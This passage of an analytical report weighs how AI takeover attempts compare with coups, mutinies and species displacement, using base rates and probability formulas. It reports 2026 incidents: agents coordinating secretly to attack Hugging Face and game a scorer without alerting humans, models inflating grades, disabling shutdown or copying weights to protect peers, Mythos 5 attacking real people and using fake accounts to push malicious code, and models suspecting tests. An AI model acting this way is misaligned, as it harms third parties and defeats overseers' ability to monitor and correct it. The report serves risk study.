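3. A system that is about to be replaced tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
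4. A person demonstrates the deception.
5. Another AI system demonstrates it.

The critic thought similarity would reduce only the last. Hubinger thought it would also reduce the second and third, because a coordinated attempt is harder to bungle and a system has less to lose from being replaced by one with similar aims.

The earlier formula for keeping a secret shows why similarity matters so much. It assumed that each person decided independently whether to talk. If a plot's members make only k independent decisions between them, and each decision has a chance q of exposing the plot, the chance that it stays secret is

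(1 − q)ᵏ.

Suppose a thousand copies of a model know about a plot, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it. If every copy decides independently, the plot is almost certain to be revealed. If they all make the same decision, the plot has a 99% chance of staying secret, and if they form ten groups that each decide as one, the chance is about 90%. A plot among a thousand copies could therefore be as hard to uncover as one among a handful of people.

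### Twelve hundred agents and no informers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt works for the AI safety group Redwood Research.

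OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. An estimated 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be hacked in the way the instructions require. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found signs of other agents in a shared software store, and began leaving messages there. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most were trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work.

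None of the agents alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of reporting the others, the chance that none would do so would have been about six in a million. So each agent must have been very unlikely to report, or their decisions were strongly correlated. Both are plausible, since about 95% of the agents were copies of one research model.

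But the agents were also in a poor position to inform. One noted that there was no user to tell, and another decided that reporting some exposed passwords wasn't its task. None looked for another way to report. Gabriel's informers had a slaveholder nearby to warn. The incident is therefore good evidence that these models did not inform on each other by default, but weak evidence about what they would do if reporting were easy and rewarded.

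Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to join. Another asked on the message board whether to email a real person for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected. Despite these scruples, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

It's less clear that the agents were loyal to each other. When Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 wanted to help their peers or the group (an agent could have several motives). Some agents did take serious risks for the others, but according to one researcher, they had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

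Although the agents were copies of one model, they couldn't simply predict each other's actions. They needed names, mailboxes and rules about who could change shared files, and still got in each other's way. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign important messages cryptographically.

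### Would a model protect another model?

Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models sometimes resist the shutdown of other AI agents. *Peer preservation in LLMs* reports replicating their main findings with five models from different companies. In some tests, a model graded another agent's work, knowing that a low score would lead to the agent's shutdown. In others, it managed a server that held the agent's weights. The model also had a record of how well the two had worked together.

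The models sometimes inflated the grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another server. They tended to do this more for agents they had worked well with. But when the researchers replaced the AI agent with a human employee who faced dismissal, the four models tested were about as protective of the human. This looks more like reluctance to get a colleague removed than solidarity among AI systems. The replication used only 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

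These results are a reason not to let a model guard another model it has worked with for a long time. They don't suggest that models would side with each other against humans. Some models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused the task, which is at least easy for a developer to notice.

There is better evidence that models can share a flaw without communicating. In July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but other companies'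 models behaved similarly. This supports Carlsmith's view that many systems could be misaligned at once.

### Copying and speed

Human plotters have to recruit, and anyone they approach might report them. An AI system that can start copies of itself gains helpers with the same skills, and probably similar aims, without this risk. It can also pass on almost everything it knows. In the Hugging Face incident, a copy with the same task and a much larger budget later joined the agent that had founded the main message board. The founder sent the copy its notes, and the copy went on to direct hundreds of other agents.

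This also makes it harder to stamp out a plan. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased an earlier message board. New agents started work on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours some had again found a way to exchange messages. They probably repeated what earlier agents had done because they had similar training and faced similar obstacles.

However, the agents' organisation was fragile. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped running at the same time, including all the main coordinators Wijk and colleagues had identified. The investigators think an outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. The agents relied on leaders, as human rebels often do, and all ran on computers that OpenAI controlled. As discussed earlier, copies on other people's computers would be harder to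 stop.

The attack developed quickly. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. About 30 hours later, the agents could run their own programs on the company's servers.

People needed much longer to understand what had happened. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI services. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the attackers ran on. They found no case in which these agents had lied to them, but could not rule out that they had.

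Speed would help an AI system most in the first hours of an attempt, when human plotters also have their biggest advantage. It would help less with moving soldiers, building factories or winning people's trust. Defenders can automate their responses too, and switching off a computer takes no longer when the system running on it is fast.

### Fear of punishment

A human plotter can lose everything if a coup fails, while deletion may matter little to one copy of an AI system if other copies will carry on its work. By the earlier formula, a plotter who would lose only a tenth as much from failure as it would gain from success needs just a 9% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile. Plotters with less to fear would therefore make more attempts at worse odds, and more of those attempts would fail.

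Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident behaved roughly like this. They believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but might give the others useful information. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, but agreed after others urged it on. It reasoned that it had little to lose because its chances were already close to zero. An officer who expects to be purged might reason the same way.

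Other agents were more careful. The one that first proposed experiments to learn about the scorer cancelled its own because it judged that the risk of failing its task outweighed the benefit. But these agents were weighing a test score, not their long-term survival. A system with long-term goals might be as deterred by retraining as a human plotter is by prison, because retraining could erase those goals.

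### Legitimacy

Soldiers and officials often accept a general who seizes power because generals have ruled before and somebody has to govern. Few people would see an AI system as a possible ruler in the same way. An attempt that people recognised as an AI takeover would also give rival parties, armies and countries a common enemy. These differences should lower an AI system's chances, though none of the historical cases tests this directly because all the rulers were human.

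An AI system could avoid the problem by working through people who don't know what they are helping. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports a small example in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

Mythos 5 invented supporters to make its demands look more widely shared, like plotters who announce on the radio that the army has joined them. But deceiving one software maintainer is much easier than deceiving an army whose officers can call each other and may have known their commanders for years. The incident shows that a model may try this kind of deception without being asked, but it is weak evidence of whether the deception would work on a government.

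### Capability that grows between attempts

Human plotters can learn from earlier failures, but their basic abilities change little from one generation to the next. AI developers release more capable models every few months. An AI attempt that fails this year is therefore weaker evidence about attempts next year than a failed coup is about later coups.

Aschenbrenner hoped that a frightening failure would lead governments to stop development of the most dangerous systems while people used safer ones to work on the problem. Carlsmith doubted this, partly because the system would have to be capable enough to scare the whole world but not to succeed, which might be a narrow range.

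How long AI systems stayed within that range would depend on how fast they improved. Suppose a takeover requires r times as much capability as a frightening failure, and capability doubles every d months. The range then lasts for

d × log₂ r months.

Faster progress leaves less time to respond to a warning. If r is 4, that time is four years when capability doubles every two years, but only eight months when it doubles every four months. This is a rough illustration, because capability isn't really a single number.

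The 2026 incidents give some idea of how long defenders need to respond. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. It was ready to resume most testing about two months after the incident. New laws or international agreements would probably take much longer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators describes the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last.

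### What developers can do that rulers can't

Even a ruler with secret police informers in every barracks has to guess what officers are thinking, whereas an AI developer can read a model's written reasoning, study its internal workings, test it in thousands of staged situations, retrain it and switch it off.

After the incidents with its Claude models, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for signs of unauthorised internet use, but missed a batch that contained a fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, using an automated first stage to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. People could not have read that many, but a Claude model might miss or excuse the same things as the Claude models it was checking.

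Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also judges that the company is likely to prevent a catastrophe if it knows a model is misaligned or if the misalignment appears only in some situations, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is both unknown and pervasive. The report considers severe misalignment of that kind very unlikely.

Humans also have the advantage of physical control. Aschenbrenner pointed out that AI systems need computing power, so a government could block chip shipments or bomb the data centres of a system that got out of control. Carlsmith replied that training a system takes far more computing power than running it. A dangerous system might need only a modest share of the world's computers, and could gain access to them by purchase, hacking or deception. People might also be too unsure of the danger to attack a data centre.

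These powers are greatest while the developer still has every copy of the system and knows that something is wrong. Inspection and testing are meant to detect problems, but they are becoming less reliable.

### When a model suspects a test

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and warned that AI oversight could become harder. That December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

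AI models increasingly suspect they are being tested, which makes test results harder to interpret. A ruler who sends someone posing as a plotter to test an officer's loyalty learns little if the officer recognises the trick, because both loyal and disloyal officers will refuse. If a model suspected a test in nine out of ten runs, and a tester trusted only the runs where it didn't, the tester would need 1,000 runs to get 100 usable results.

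That may be too strict, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of a test had influenced something the model did. It judged that this had happened in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

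The same uncertainty affects the evidence that retraining works. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5, but disagreed about the reason. The newer models may have been better trained or better at noticing tests.

An AI system that suspects every opportunity is a trap may hold back outside tests too, just as conspirators who think every recruit could be an informer often do nothing. But in the AISI incident, Mythos 5 used the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model says it thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret, because it could come from a safe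 model or from one waiting for a real opportunity.

The table compares an AI system's position with that of a human plotter.

| Difference | Effect on a takeover's chances | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model may not inform on each other | Raises them | Moderate: about 1,200 agents stayed silent, but they had no easy way to report |
| Different AI systems may have conflicting aims | Lowers them for a joint attempt, but may not keep humans in control | Weak: mostly argument |
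| A system can add copies without recruiting anyone | Raises them | Moderate on a developer's own computers, weaker elsewhere |
| AI systems act much faster than people | Raises them, especially in the first hours | Strong for hacking, weak for controlling territory or institutions |
| AI systems may fear punishment less | Leads to more attempts, but more of them fail | Weak: the agents were risking test scores |
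| Few people would accept an AI system as ruler | Lowers them, unless the system hides behind people | Weak: no historical case tests it |
| Capability grows between attempts | Raises them for later attempts | Strong that capability grows, weak on whether it outpaces defences |
| Developers can inspect, test, retrain and switch off a system | Lowers them | Strong while developers control every copy, weak after an escape |
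| Models often suspect that they are being tested | Makes inspection and testing less reliable | Strong that suspicion is common, weak on how much it changes behaviour |

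## Which past events are the right comparison for an AI takeover?

The right comparison depends on how able the AI system is relative to the people opposing it. Coups, insurgencies and revolts resemble an attempt by a system about as able as its opponents, while an attempt by a far more able system would be more like the way humans displaced other species. Estimates of the risk therefore depend heavily on how large a gap in ability people expect, and past events provide the least evidence about the largest gaps.

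### One event, many base rates

An AI takeover would be a seizure of power, the failure of a new product and the arrival of a new kind of intelligent agent, so it would belong to several classes of events at once. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such classes the reference class problem. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports an argument by the philosopher Alan Hájek that practically every interpretation of probability faces some version of this problem, though critics usually raise it against people who define probability as a frequency. Even if one class is the right one, a forecaster may have no way of finding out which.

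*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It collects base rates that might be a starting point for estimating the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within fifty years.

| Class | What the rate measures | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged threats to human survival | Estimated chance of extinction from asteroids, biological weapons and similar threats | 0.005% |
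| Consumer products | Serious defects, such as those behind car recalls and drug withdrawals | 2.3% |
| Threatening inventions | Human extinctions caused by earlier inventions (none so far) | 3.9% |
| Much more intelligent species | Extinctions of other species after such a species appears | 6.7% |

The highest rate is more than a thousand times the lowest. Even within one class, the same extinctions give different rates depending on which species we average over. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived, so the rate is 50% if we count only humans. There are eight living species of great ape including humans, and the other seven have caused no known extinctions, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. Averaged over roughly 450 species of primate, the rate falls to 0.1%.

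A reader of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that the other human species *Homo sapiens* met are a closer match, since they competed with us for much the same resources. Freitas-Groff replied that perhaps one of about 18 species, the Neanderthals, died out because of us, but found the evidence too unclear to use.

### Four tests for a comparison

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* points out that no two things are alike in every way, so the things compared in an argument by analogy need to be alike only in the respects that matter to its conclusion. Four seem to matter most to whether an attempt to seize power succeeds.

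| Past events | Starting position | Gap in ability | Size of the prize | Need for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups | Inside the state, often armed | Small | One government | High: other units must join or stand aside |
| Insurgencies | Outside the government, usually in hiding | Small, and the rebels are often worse armed | One country or region | High: recruits, suppliers and silent neighbours |
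| Revolts | Under the direct control of others | Small | Freedom or better treatment, rarely a state | High: fellow captives or crew |
| Conquests by small forces | Outside, with a distant base | Large in some kinds of fighting | An empire or a trade route | High: local allies |
| States and companies held back by rivals | In the open, with great resources | Small between the main rivals | A market or region, sometimes a continent | High: workers, soldiers and customers |
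| Humans displacing other species | Living among them | Very large | Most of the world's usable land | None from the species displaced |

An AI system on its developer's computers would start in a position somewhere between a coup plotter's and a sailor's. It fits the human cases less well on the other three tests. The prize is much larger than any coup plotter's, which is a reason to put the system's chance of success below the success rate of coups. But a system that can copy itself needs fewer recruits and may be much more able than its opponents, which could put its chance above that rate. We can't say in general whether the rate is too high or too low.

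The need for help could also shrink in ways that have no human parallel. Forethought warns that a chief executive could use AI to build secret loyalties into other AI systems. A misaligned system that did research for its developer might do the same, and so gain allies without having to persuade them.

Only humans' displacement of other species involves both a very large gap in intelligence and a prize comparable to that of an AI takeover. But the comparison fits badly in other ways. Humans train AIs, can read their reasoning, can shut them down and supply their electricity, whereas mammoths had no comparable control over humans. A large gap in intelligence also doesn't always give one species control over another. In a passage that Freitas-Groff quotes, Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

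The best comparison may change as AI improves. A takeover attempt by a system that is brilliant at hacking but ordinary at strategy is much like a coup or a mutiny. If later systems outperform whole governments at planning, research and persuasion, coups and mutinies will become less relevant.

### Rival nations and powerless chimpanzees

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith chose different reference classes in their 2021 exchange. Aschenbrenner compared misaligned AI systems to powerful states and companies, such as China and Amazon, that others keep in check. He added that when the Nazis threatened to take over the world, other countries mobilized and stopped them. On this view, history is reassuring because others have contained dangerous competitors.

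Aschenbrenner also thought societies would act quickly because they are, if anything, too cautious about new technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators halted the use of one vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and in 2020 no country ran trials that deliberately infected volunteers, which might have brought vaccines into use months earlier. Carlsmith accepted that this caution was worth bearing in mind, but cited research that makes viruses more dangerous as an example of too little caution.

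Carlsmith's main reply was that humans keep each other in check too, so no person or country rules the world, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to it. Aschenbrenner therefore needs to show that humans and the tools they control would remain serious competitors, which doesn't follow from the existence of many powerful AI systems.

Carlsmith described two ways humans might stay competitive. They could build safe systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which would solve the problem but may be too difficult. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as existing armies, control of computing power and narrower AI tools. Carlsmith expected those advantages to be temporary if the most advanced systems kept improving.

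This reply seems right about the limits of competition. Rival employers protect workers from each other only while they need workers, and humans have never needed much from chimpanzees. AI systems currently depend on people for a great deal, so Aschenbrenner's comparison fits the present better. Carlsmith's would fit a world where machines could do nearly all the work.

But Carlsmith's comparison deserves the same scrutiny as the ones that people worried about AI risk readily reject, such as comparisons with a toaster or Google Maps. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, for example, objects that programmers designed and coded Google Maps, whereas developers do not produce modern AI systems that way. *Against most AI risk analogies* asks whether the comparison with chimpanzees is much better. Chimpanzees did not create humans and could not pass laws about them.

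Carlsmith also admitted that anyone who expects one AI system to gain a decisive lead must explain why no human group has ever taken over the world. Carlsmith answered that technology is now more powerful, that AI could make it change much faster, and that power has tended to become more centralised. These are reasons to expect the future to differ from the past, but we can't tell from them how much it will differ.

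The two reference classes led to fairly similar numbers, though they look like opposites. Aschenbrenner gave a 20% chance that power-seeking which had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity, compared with Carlsmith's 40%. The gap is hard to interpret because Aschenbrenner mostly counted only catastrophic disempowerment. Aschenbrenner also gave a lower probability to the last step, that disempowerment would be catastrophic, and put the whole chain at about 1.3% on Carlsmith's assumptions about when such systems would arrive.

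### Cases people remember

People often use one striking event to support a view about AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* matches each of six risks with a single precedent. It pairs biological weapons with the anthrax letters of 2001, cyberattacks with the Stuxnet worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, and sudden loss of control with Chile's 1973 coup. The paper doesn't explain how the precedents were chosen.

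On the four tests, the Chilean coup is an ordinary coup. The plotters already commanded the armed forces, had no unusual advantage in ability, sought control of one country and needed thousands of soldiers to obey them. The paper itself classes sudden loss of control as the work of a single agent, which is close to the opposite of a coup by a whole military. The Chilean case is vivid for other reasons. President Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44% only six months earlier, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and tortured tens of thousands of people.

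In June 1973, a tank regiment attacked the presidential palace in Santiago, and loyal troops defeated it within hours. This attempt is less famous than the coup that succeeded that September, though the country, the president and the political crisis were the same. Someone who knew only about the June attempt might conclude that governments easily survive such attacks.

The paper uses its precedents to illustrate how each kind of harm might unfold, and it discusses how they differ from AI. It assigns no probabilities, so its choice of cases can't bias any estimate of its own. But that choice may still mislead readers who take the coup as evidence of how such attempts usually end.

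Collecting more cases doesn't solve the problem if the search begins with the feared outcome. Suppose someone worries that AI systems will be like hired protectors who turn on their employers. History supplies many examples:

- Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered an emperor in the year 193 and auctioned his throne.
- The Janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' slave infantry, killed one reforming sultan and blocked the plans of others.
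- Carthage's unpaid mercenaries rebelled and besieged loyal cities.
- In 2023, Russia's Wagner Group seized a military headquarters and sent armoured columns towards Moscow.

The list is less alarming given how these cases ended. Carthage defeated its mercenaries after more than three years of war. A later sultan destroyed the Janissaries in 1826. Wagner's leader called off the march within about a day and died in a plane crash two months later. By this report's definitions, at least two of the four were contained attempts.

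The list also leaves out protectors who did their job, such as the Swiss Guards who died defending Louis XVI's palace in 1792 and the many palace guards who served for decades without incident. A long list is useful for discovering how things can go wrong, but its length is very weak evidence of how likely they are to do so.

### Zero takeovers in 880 coup attempts

A proper count seems to avoid this problem. The Cline Center's list contains 880 overt coup attempts, successful and failed, and none of them gave anyone permanent control of humanity. Statisticians have a shortcut for such cases, called the rule of three. If something has happened in none of n independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below

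3 / n.

With no takeovers in 880 attempts, the upper limit on the true rate is about 0.34%. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no takeovers in 880 attempts would be (1 − p)⁸⁸⁰. That chance is about 5% at p = 0.34%, so seeing none would be quite surprising if the rate were any higher.

The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. Freitas-Groff uses another common method for inventions, which in effect adds half a success and half a failure to the record before calculating the rate:

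0.5 / (n + 1).

For the coups, this method gives 0.06%. With a shorter record, the answer depends heavily on what we count. The method gives a 6% chance that the next invention that seems to threaten human survival will cause extinction if we count seven such inventions in the past, and 0.6% if we count eighty.

These calculations would apply to AI only if AI attempts came from the same process that produced the coups, and they clearly don't. None of the 880 groups of plotters was trying to disempower humanity, and none could have done so by succeeding. We therefore can't conclude from the fact that none of them disempowered humanity that AI attempts to do so would rarely succeed.

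Even if the 0.34% limit did apply, it would apply to each attempt separately. With 200 independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 49%.

### Mixing three classes

Instead of choosing one class, a forecaster can give each a weight. If w is the probability that an AI attempt belongs to a class, and r is the rate of takeover in that class, the overall chance is

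w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a takeover is 0.1% if the attempt is like a coup, 5% if it is like a conquest by a small force and 50% if it is like humans displacing other species. The table shows how the overall chance changes with the weight given to each comparison.

| Weight on coups | Weight on conquests | Weight on species | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
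| 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 10% | 80% | 41% |

Changing only the weights on the three rates moves the answer from 1% to 41%. A forecaster could choose weights that give roughly the superforecasters' 5% or Carlsmith's 40% for his fifth premise.

Coups have the best data of any class but the least influence on the total. In the second row, they have 70% of the weight but contribute less than a tenth of a percentage point. Raising their rate from 0.1% to the limit of 0.34% would lift the total only from 3.8% to 4.0%. The species class has 5% of the weight and supplies about two-thirds of the total. If its rate were 6%, the average for great apes, the total would fall to 1.6%. More research on coups would therefore do little to narrow the estimate. Research on how likely a very large gap in ability is, and on whether humans could still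 resist a system with that advantage, would help more.

The result also depends on how the estimates are averaged. Freitas-Groff's weighted average probability of extinction within fifty years, across all the classes, is about 4% with the arithmetic mean but about 0.03% with the geometric mean, which gives very low estimates much more influence. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is the correct choice if the weights are the probabilities that each class is the right one, as in the formula above.

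Extinction is also a narrower outcome than takeover. Gorillas have survived the arrival of humans, so they count as survivors in a table of extinctions, but their future depends on what humans decide. Freitas-Groff also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control, with averages of 16% to 26%. These figures are not probabilities of takeover, because people might still direct the systems that held the resources. Freitas-Groff suggests that the risk of permanent disempowerment lies between the extinction and resource estimates, which is a wide range.

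### Causes or frequencies?

One response is to use history only to explain why attempts to seize power succeed or fail, not to estimate how often they succeed. Those explanations can still apply when much else has changed.

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* lists 11 catastrophes since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. If we count only those that killed at least 10%, the rate drops to 0.2% a year. The rate depends on the threshold, but the causes follow a pattern. The worst epidemics struck populations that famine had already weakened, and many famines and epidemics followed political turmoil. Even if we trust neither rate, we could learn from this pattern to watch most carefully for AI takeover attempts during a war or another crisis. The conquest of Mexico and the revolution in Haiti also support this conclusion.

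People can nearly always find a causal argument that favours what they already believe. Whenever a base rate looks reassuring, someone worried about AI can imagine a system capable enough to be an exception, and then no past event could change their mind. A sceptic can just as easily make the opposite mistake, arguing that every earlier fear of a new technology was exaggerated and refusing to consider how AI works.

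Probabilities based on judgement alone are also hard to check. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI development, uses a 75% chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed, and about 40% if governments cap the risk that companies may take. It takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It also uses 25% as an alternative to the 75%. The paper explicitly treats these numbers as scenario inputs, not estimates, but readers could easily forget that when they see the results.

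Freitas-Groff defends base rates by citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that forecasts based on similar past cases are usually more realistic than those based on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock's research also found that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it. This is good evidence for using base rates in ordinary forecasting, where similar cases are plentiful, but weaker evidence when the main dispute is whether any past case is similar. Yudkowsky complains that people often use such comparisons to end a discussion. Freitas-Groff responds by treating them as the start of one, and adds that using a range of reference classes at least shows which assumptions someone needs to reach a very high or very low estimate.

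Frequencies can also help test how much a cause matters. One argument is that AI systems would do better than human plotters because copies of one model might not betray each other. The Cline Center's list of 281 foiled conspiracies allows a rough test. If nobody had stopped these plots, and they had then succeeded as often as other attempts, the success rate for all known plots would have risen from 41% to 54%. That is a real advantage, but far from a guarantee of success. The true effect could be much larger if fear of betrayal kept many other plots off the list. The claim that secrecy would be decisive for an AI system therefore depends either on there having been many such plots, or on the system having other advantages once it acted.
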